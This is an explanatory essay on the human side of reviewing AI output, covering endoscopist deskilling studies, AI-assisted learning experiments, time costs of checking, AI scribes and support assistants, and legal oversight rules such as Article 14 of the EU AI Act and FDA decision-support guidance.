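In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) follows endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before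 they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| With AI | 25.3% of 734 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 39.5% of 651 |
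| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Fall in unaided detection that the study had an 80% chance of finding | About 6 points | About 5 points | About 8 points |

The last row is a rough calculation from the numbers of examinations. Neither study could reliably find a fall of two or three points.

#### The Polish result

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists without access to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced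 to 1,382 after. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

The detection rate in examinations with AI is a reason to suspect a change in the patients. Pooled trials suggest that AI raises adenoma detection by about eight percentage points, yet the Polish rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced. A change in the patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could also reduce detection with AI, and the difference could be due to chance.

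The fall was also uneven. Detection among the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 2.9-point drop among the 14 men could be due to chance. Some of the women's drop may have occurred because groups that start with unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Sánchez describes the study as a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

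If AI did cause the fall, reduced effort is a better explanation than lost skill. These endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The study ended about three months after the AI was introduced, and they still did almost half of their examinations without it. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in that time. But someone used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less closely when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest much the same, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on.

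#### The Norwegian result

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was in use. After its removal, their detection rate was 36.3%, higher than before AI, mostly because of a change in who did the examinations. Three endoscopists with low detection rates did 44% of the group's examinations in the first phase and only 12% in the last. If all seven had kept their original rates, this change alone would have raised the group's rate to 35.8%. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds of a detection were almost the same before and after AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

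For the experienced group the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), a range from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible. But AI had not improved their detection, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it.

The Norwegian study had no comparison group either. An average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases for the inexperienced endoscopists, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss of skill. They also saw fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease in the last phase, and endoscopists found polyps less often in such patients. The endoscopists estimated the size of each polyp themselves, which is less reliable than the laboratory analysis needed to identify an adenoma.

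#### What the two studies support

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that AI may weaken unaided detection while people are using it, and that the effect may fade after they stop. Both sets of results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that AI had no effect on skill and Poland's patients changed. Neither study is evidence of a lasting loss, and neither followed endoscopists through years of continuous use.

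A three-year Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues found that endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Effort after the machine is gone

Experiments can measure effort more directly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions, with or without help from GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning for the last three questions. Participants could skip questions and lost nothing for wrong answers, so a skip was a sign that someone had stopped trying.

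| Last three questions | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken without AI. The gap was smaller, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

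In all three experiments, skipped questions account for about half of the gap in correct answers. People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so lower effort is a likely cause. Missed learning may also contribute, since the people without AI had just practised on several problems. Participants' pay did not depend on accuracy, and the test came immediately, so the effect may be weaker or shorter in doctors examining patients.

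### Learning a task with AI at hand

The evidence on missed learning is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned beginners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

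According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not reliably faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, where programmers had to identify what was wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

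Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%. But each group had only about a dozen people, and they chose their own approach, so the first group may have been more interested in learning from the start. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what either group would remember a month later.

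In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested whether a different design could prevent the harm. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics that their teachers had already covered. Some had a plain chat program based on GPT-4. Others had a version with guardrails, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of solutions. A third group had only their notes and textbook. The Hechinger Report describes four 90-minute sessions, with whole classrooms randomly assigned to the three conditions.

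| Compared with pupils without AI | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT-4 with guardrails | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils using the AI without guardrails often asked it for the answer and copied it. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they did not think they had learned less. The guardrails largely removed the harm but added no measurable benefit, even though pupils who had them did more than twice as well during practice.

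AI can help or harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a single study session raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations without AI, and by about a quarter more with it. Part of the advantage remained a week later. In contrast, Fan cites a 120-participant experiment by Barcaui in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

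One explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and use AI to explain or check. Some of the classroom tutoring trials also suggest this. Fan considers the explanation a strong candidate but not established. Researchers have randomly assigned tools, but people still decide how much of the thinking to do themselves.

### The accountants

A loss of skill can go unnoticed for as long as the automation works. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had handled the accounting for its fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value each year. In 2015 the company decided to replace the software with a general accounting system that did not automate this work.

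The accountants then had to calculate depreciation themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found they had lost some of the expertise they needed. They described the work as cumbersome and thought mistakes were likely. The software did not use modern AI, but the arrangement was similar because the accountants were still responsible for figures that a machine produced.

This case study is based on 18 interviews, and few of the interviewees worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had tested their skills before the software arrived, and some of the difficulty may have come from the extra workload or the unfamiliar new system. But the study covers a much longer period than the colonoscopy studies or the experiments. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how skill loss can build up. As people rely more on software, they pay less attention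 to what it is doing and practise less, which makes them more reliant on it. Workers and their managers may not notice this happening.

### Why a reviewer needs the skill

A reviewer who could not have done the task correctly has little chance of noticing that the machine did it wrong. The number of errors she corrects is roughly

machine errors × share she would get right alone × retention rate.

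In the earlier example with the stronger machine, the doctor alone would have been right in 20 of the 50 cases that the program got wrong, and she corrected 16 of them. If her skill declines until she would be right in only 10, she corrects 8. The final results then contain eight more errors per 1,000 cases, too few for most hospitals to notice. The debugging scores in the coding experiment matter because debugging, the skill that suffered most, is the one a programmer needs to review code written by AI.

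Checking work sometimes takes less skill than doing it. A packer who doesn't know how to find the best arrangement can still see that a box won't close, and a programmer can test code she could not have written, at least for the errors the test covers.

In the long run, never learning a skill could do more damage than losing one. Today's experienced reviewers learned their work before AI was introduced, and Bainbridge worried in 1983 that later generations would not have the same chance to learn.

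### Skills that can safely lapse

People have long let skills go when tools made them unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting, after typing became available, and changing gears by hand, after automatic transmissions did. Practising an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. As machines improve, this argument will apply to more skills.

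People can safely lose a skill to a machine only under certain conditions. The machine must be reliable in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, or its failures must be obvious and leave time for someone else to step in. The skill must not be one that people need in order to learn another they still use. Liu, Christian and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but pupils must understand before they can learn algebra. Finally, nobody should still be responsible for checking the work if the check requires the lost skill.

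Changing gears meets these conditions for most drivers, but finding polyps does not, because the software gives no sign when it misses one. The accountants could probably have done without the ability to calculate depreciation by hand, as long as they kept the software. But accountants can be legally responsible for a company's tax reports, so they needed to know the rules well enough to recognise a wrong figure.

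### Safeguards

The most common proposal for preserving skill is regular work without the machine, as Bainbridge suggested. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot. The Polish centres had an accidental version of this because the AI was off on some days, but unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, the unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But neither colonoscopy study compared endoscopists who had AI-free sessions with others who always used AI, so the sessions may still have prevented a larger fall.

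AI-free sessions also make care worse when the AI is good. If AI raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points, a hospital that turns it off for 100 of every 1,000 patients will miss adenomas in about eight more of those 100. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, and the endoscopist could find out immediately what she had missed. Human-first review would also keep people in practice, though it saves no labour.

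Tool designers can also leave more of the work to the learner, and randomised experiments have tested this. The guardrails in the Turkish school are one example. Fan describes another, by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A simpler option is to make help more expensive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could buy help from an AI. Their average reward per puzzle session rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The order is as expected, but the evidence is weak even for the difference between cheap help and none (one-sided *p* < 0.10).

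All these tests involved learners. To protect experienced workers' skills, an employer first has to know whether they are declining. Routine results take a long time to show this. A hospital would need about 800 examinations without AI before the change and another 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one endoscopist's unaided detection rate. Testing her on recorded examinations with known polyps would give an answer much sooner. But an endoscopist who knows she is being tested will probably try her hardest, so a good score would show that she still has the skill, but not whether she uses it on an ordinary day when the AI is off.

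## Time spent checking, workload and the content of jobs

Practising without AI takes time, and saving time is often the reason for introducing AI in the first place. Suppose a person needs *T* minutes to do a task, *C* minutes to check the machine's version and *R* minutes to repair a wrong one. If a share *p* of the outputs are wrong, the machine saves time only when

*C* + *pR* < *T*.

If a task takes ten minutes by hand and another ten to redo when the machine gets it wrong, using the machine with a three-minute check saves time as long as fewer than 70% of the outputs are wrong. With a nine-minute check, that threshold falls to 10%. Time spent writing instructions for the machine and waiting for its answer also counts towards *C*.

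### The pressure to check less

More accurate models save a careful reviewer little time. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and its output takes nine minutes to check, she saves only one minute, even if the model never makes a mistake. To save more, she has to check faster, and faster checks usually miss more errors.

Suppose the machine gets five of every 100 tasks wrong. The nine-minute check catches four of the errors and the three-minute check catches two. Without the machine, the 100 tasks would take 1,000 minutes.

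| | Minutes for 100 tasks, including repairs | Tasks per hour | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-minute check | 940 | 6 | 1 |
| Three-minute check | 320 | 19 | 3 |

The quick check saves 620 more minutes than the careful check but lets two more errors through, so the careful check is worth the time only if each escaped error does more harm than losing about five hours of work. That is rarely true of an error in a weekly quiz but could easily be true of one in a prescription. However, a manager sees the difference in speed the same day and may never trace an error back to the check. If she bases everyone's targets on the fastest reviewers, the careful reviewers will miss them.

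Some tools add a check without removing any work. A radiologist who reads the whole scan, which takes *T* minutes, and then checks the software's marks, which takes *C* minutes, spends *T* + *C* minutes in total. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false.

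### Doctors' notes

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the note, which the doctor reviews and edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or their usual methods for two months. Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those assigned to DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

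Nabla saved little time in absolute terms. According to 24x7, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group. That 23-second difference would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day about eight minutes. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been closer to 80 seconds. They probably chose visits where they expected it to help, so it might save less time in the others.

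A second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, introduced an AI scribe to different groups of clinicians at different times. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The wider evidence is less clear. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of many such studies, reports an average effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −1.10 to 0.61, which includes both a large saving and a substantial increase.

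When an AI scribe reduces the time doctors spend writing, visits do not always get shorter. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated appointments, documentation took 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But visits with a scribe were not reliably shorter once they included the time doctors spent reviewing and editing the drafts.

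Doctors reported lighter workloads more consistently than they saved time. In the Los Angeles trial, physicians' ratings of task load fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale with DAX, which hardly saved them any time, and by 32 points with Nabla. Mass General Brigham compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, and concluded that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, or doctors may like looking at the patient instead of the keyboard. Everyone also knew who had the new tool, which can influence survey answers.

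Physicians in the Los Angeles trial said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts. They could report only the ones they noticed, so the trial can't show how much of the time saving came from light checking.

### Marking and lesson preparation

A teacher marking an essay reads it, then writes a mark and comments. Suppose reading takes her six minutes and writing takes four, and she can check a mark and comments drafted by a program in one minute. If she still reads every essay, the program saves her three minutes per essay, or an hour and a half for a class of 30. She can save more time only by reading less, but then she has no independent opinion to compare with the program's mark.

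Lesson materials are often quicker to check. A mathematics teacher can work through a generated worksheet in a few minutes and replace a bad question. But teachers also prepare to teach a lesson by planning it, so a teacher who starts from a generated plan still has to spend time learning it. If she skips that step, the lesson may suffer, as may have happened in the trial that FutureEd described. A study of teachers' time should therefore also measure what happens in class.

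### The scientists' seven hours

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They mostly spent the time on more research.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking gains just over five hours.

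About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI doubles the number its staff produce from ten to 20, after a year it will have 120 untested ideas and will have run no more experiments than before. It will make more discoveries only if someone can pick out the better ideas. Employees at Procter & Gamble did this less well with AI.

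In an example from Google DeepMind, a team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before the team published its answer, one member described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own hypothesis first. That would have saved years of searching, but the team's laboratory work was still needed to show which of the five was right.

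Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists for the survey through online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. The hours are also the scientists' own estimates, and an experiment with programmers found that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

### Novices and experts

The time condition suggests that slower workers save more time. Suppose checking takes five minutes and one output in ten needs redoing. A novice who needs 20 minutes for the task spends an average of seven with the machine and saves 13. An expert who needs six minutes spends an average of 5.6 and saves less than half a minute. But the novice is less likely to catch a mistake when checking, so may save time but let more errors through.

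Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, to suggest replies during text chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. In the 2024 version of the paper, the gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

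The assistant seems to have passed on the best agents' habits, which would be of little use to other experts. Some of the improvement lasted when the software was down, so agents probably learned from it instead of only copying its output.

A randomised experiment at Alibaba found a larger loss among top-rated agents. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied agents who handle refunds, returns and similar problems, often in several chats at once. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The table shows the effect of access to the assistant, by agents' earlier customer ratings.

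| Earlier ratings | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers returning with the same problem within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 5.9% shorter | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | 2.3% shorter | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | No clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

Comparing each group with similar agents who lacked the assistant should account for any drift back towards the average. The weakest agents' gain is still surprisingly large given that they used the assistant only 39% of the time.

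Over-reliance probably does not explain the decline among the best agents, because they used the assistant least and followed it least closely. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted these agents' routine. When they had it, they spent more time in other chats, often opening new ones, and took about 17% longer to reply in the final stage of a conversation. This is consistent with the rise in returning customers, but the researchers did not randomly assign how agents divided their attention, so the cause remains uncertain.

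METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). These developers were working on their own projects, which they knew well, so they were already quick without AI.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten who had also taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results could be due to chance, but METR thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20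 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others.

METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that newer models make developers materially faster. The models available at the end of 2026 are stronger still, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to programming today. It is still a useful warning against trusting people's impressions of their own speed.

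*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that reported time savings across jobs rose steeply with education, income and seniority. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight hours or more a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. A junior agent can gain more than a senior one in the same job, while a lawyer or manager gains more than either because a larger share of their work consists of tasks that AI can do.

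### Where the saved time goes

Saving time on tasks does not necessarily shorten the working day. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of eleven occupations in Denmark in 2024, in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours. Rowe (2025), in *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay*, describes savings of about the same size and no significant effect on hours or pay. These figures predate the current models and agents.

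*AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports an analysis of 9,140 office workers by the monitoring company ActivTrak, which found that AI users' working days were up to 90 minutes longer. This may be because people with too much to do are more likely to turn to AI. But separate research at Berkeley suggests that AI widens people's responsibilities, which would lengthen the day even if each task took less time.

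### Fewer routine cases

When a machine takes over routine work, the remaining work changes even if the hours stay the same. Suppose a claims handler spends 350 minutes a day on 30 easy cases at five minutes each and ten hard ones at 20 minutes each. If a machine takes the easy cases and her employer fills the time with hard ones, she will handle 17 or 18 cases a day instead of 40. She works just as long, without the easy cases that gave her a rest, but a target based on the number of cases would make her look less than half as productive.

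At Alibaba, customers first talk to a chatbot and can reach a human agent only if it fails to solve their problem. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists took longer to read the scans that the software did not tag as normal than those it did. Some of the developers in METR's second experiment had changed the kinds of tasks they took on, and some worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

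Checking AI output becomes a larger part of the job, but people do not check all of it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The figure leaves out any checking they did outside the chat.

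The effect on beginners is harder to measure. They often start with easy cases, so routing those cases to a machine removes practice as well as work. Employers might respond by hiring fewer beginners, or they might hire more, since the customer-support assistant made new agents productive sooner and fewer of them quit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring or wages and leave both possibilities open. They also raise the concern that future models may have fewer original solutions to learn from, because the best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work.

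### Radiologists after Hinton's advice

Radiology is the best-known test of predictions that AI will replace a profession. About a decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026), an opinion article associated with the AI company HOPPR, says that the shortage of radiologists has continued while the number of scans keeps growing.

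Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's advice with a shortage of 600 imaging workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. These workers are technologists, who operate the scanners but do not interpret the images. The shortage limits how many patients a hospital can scan, but it is not evidence about whether software can do a radiologist's job.

A shortage of radiologists is better evidence against the prediction, but AI may still have saved work. If software cut the time per scan by 20% and the number of scans rose by 40%, radiologists would have 12% more work, compared with 40% more without the software. Savings on one kind of scan can also have little effect on the whole job. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced screen readings by 44%, but the trial covered only breast screening, which is just one part of radiologists' work.

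Hinton's advice combined a forecast about what software could do with a forecast about jobs. The forecast about software has partly come true, since the program that Agarwal and colleagues tested was already more accurate than most of the radiologists in their experiment. The forecast about jobs has not come true, but Vara's software received its certificate to clear mammograms without a radiologist only in September 2026, so until then breast screening had mostly tested AI as an assistant to radiologists, not as a replacement.

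Mistakes in planning training posts are serious because radiologists take years to train. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, expects trainees to hand over some repetitive work to AI but still learn enough to recognise its mistakes. A health service could anticipate replacement by tracking radiologists' hours per scan and the number of scans. If hours per scan fall faster than the number of scans rises, the service will eventually need fewer radiologists, even if it still has vacancies.

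## Responsibility and the legal duty of human oversight

Even when a hospital no longer needs a radiologist to read every scan, the law may still require a person to supervise the software. The most detailed rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law whose strictest duties apply to uses of AI it classes as *high-risk*.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the *deployer*, the organisation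 that uses it, such as a hospital or school.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the reviewer to do. The last column gives obstacles from the evidence on reviewers.

| Clause | The reviewer must be able to | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | An average accuracy figure does not show which cases the system gets wrong |
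| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A citation on the right subject can look like proof |
| (d) | Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Overriding takes time and may bring blame |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | Stopping a plant is expensive |

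Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only in its fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. For other uses, the article seems to allow a person to supervise the system as a whole.

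Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum error-detection rate or review time per case, and a provider can comply without showing that reviewers reduce errors. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate duty to train staff is now weaker. Organisations must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

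### Dates and high-risk uses

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)) and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that reaches the market before the 2027 date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a modification, which matters for state schools and hospitals.

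| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Triage of emergency patients (2027); AI in medical devices that need outside approval (2028) | Software that only schedules appointments |
| School | Admissions, placement by level, marking that counts towards a final grade, monitoring exams for cheating (2027) | Language apps that pupils choose to use; checking homework for plagiarism |
| Industry | Safety components in water, gas or electricity supply; software that evaluates workers (2027) | Tools that only improve efficiency or performance, if their failure would endanger nobody |

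In the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a program that proposes marks is high-risk even if a teacher confirms them, but one that looks for unusual patterns in a teacher's finished marks can qualify for an exemption because it doesn't replace the teacher's judgement. The law is therefore more lenient when machines check people, the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues favoured in 1951. The Commission excludes plagiarism checks from the high-risk category because pupils do homework unsupervised and the rule on cheating covers only tests. The same reasoning would probably exclude AI-writing detectors for homework, although a false accusation can harm a student as much as a wrong mark.

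For factories, the amendment removed much of the overlap between the AI Act and the EU Machinery Regulation. Machinery with AI needs to meet only the safety rules for its sector, provided these give equivalent protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to clarify the details. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, relies more on design than on an attentive reviewer. For example, a machine that learns must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

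### American decision-support software and English exams

In the United States, the possibility of human review can exempt software from regulation as a medical device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance from January, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), explains four conditions for the exemption, all of which must hold:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
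2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Mammography software fails the first condition, but a program that uses a patient's record and published guidelines to list treatments for kidney disease can meet all four. The FDA recommends that such software include a plain-language description of its method, data and test results, and flag missing patient information.

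Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA notes that automation bias grows under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from ordinary records may therefore avoid regulation, while one that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours would not. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only that one. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one recommendation is appropriate.

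The exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the advice, which is much easier to establish than whether she reviews it well. The physicians who used CORA could read the passages it cited but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, requires human judgement in marking. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) states that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks the regulator's rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* bases this on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who makes judgements about a learner's attainment. Ofqual considers AI more promising for training markers and checking their work.

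Ofqual's reasons for requiring a human assessor include inaccuracy, bias and a student's right to challenge a mark. Better models may resolve the concern about accuracy. The right to challenge is a stronger reason to keep people involved, since an examiner has to be able to explain why an answer earned its mark. But the requirement does not guarantee much human judgement, because a marker who confirms every proposed mark after a glance still formally meets the definition of an assessor.

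### Green's argument

Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Green argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies require, because the evidence shows that they judge algorithms' advice poorly and often fail to correct its errors. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it and so avoid asking whether it should use the system at all. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

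Much of this criticism applies to Article 14. It names automation bias but requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that the article does not address the complacency that accurate systems encourage. However, the Act also requires accuracy, good data and risk management, so a provider cannot lawfully substitute human oversight for a sound system.

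One reply to Green is that a reviewer can catch gross failures even if she misses subtle ones. If a faulty update makes a marking program wrong on half of all essays, a teacher who carefully reads ten essays is almost certain to see an error, but she has only about a 10% chance of seeing one if the program is wrong on 1%. Reviewers can also supply missing context, as the car-parts merchants did for products with little sales history.

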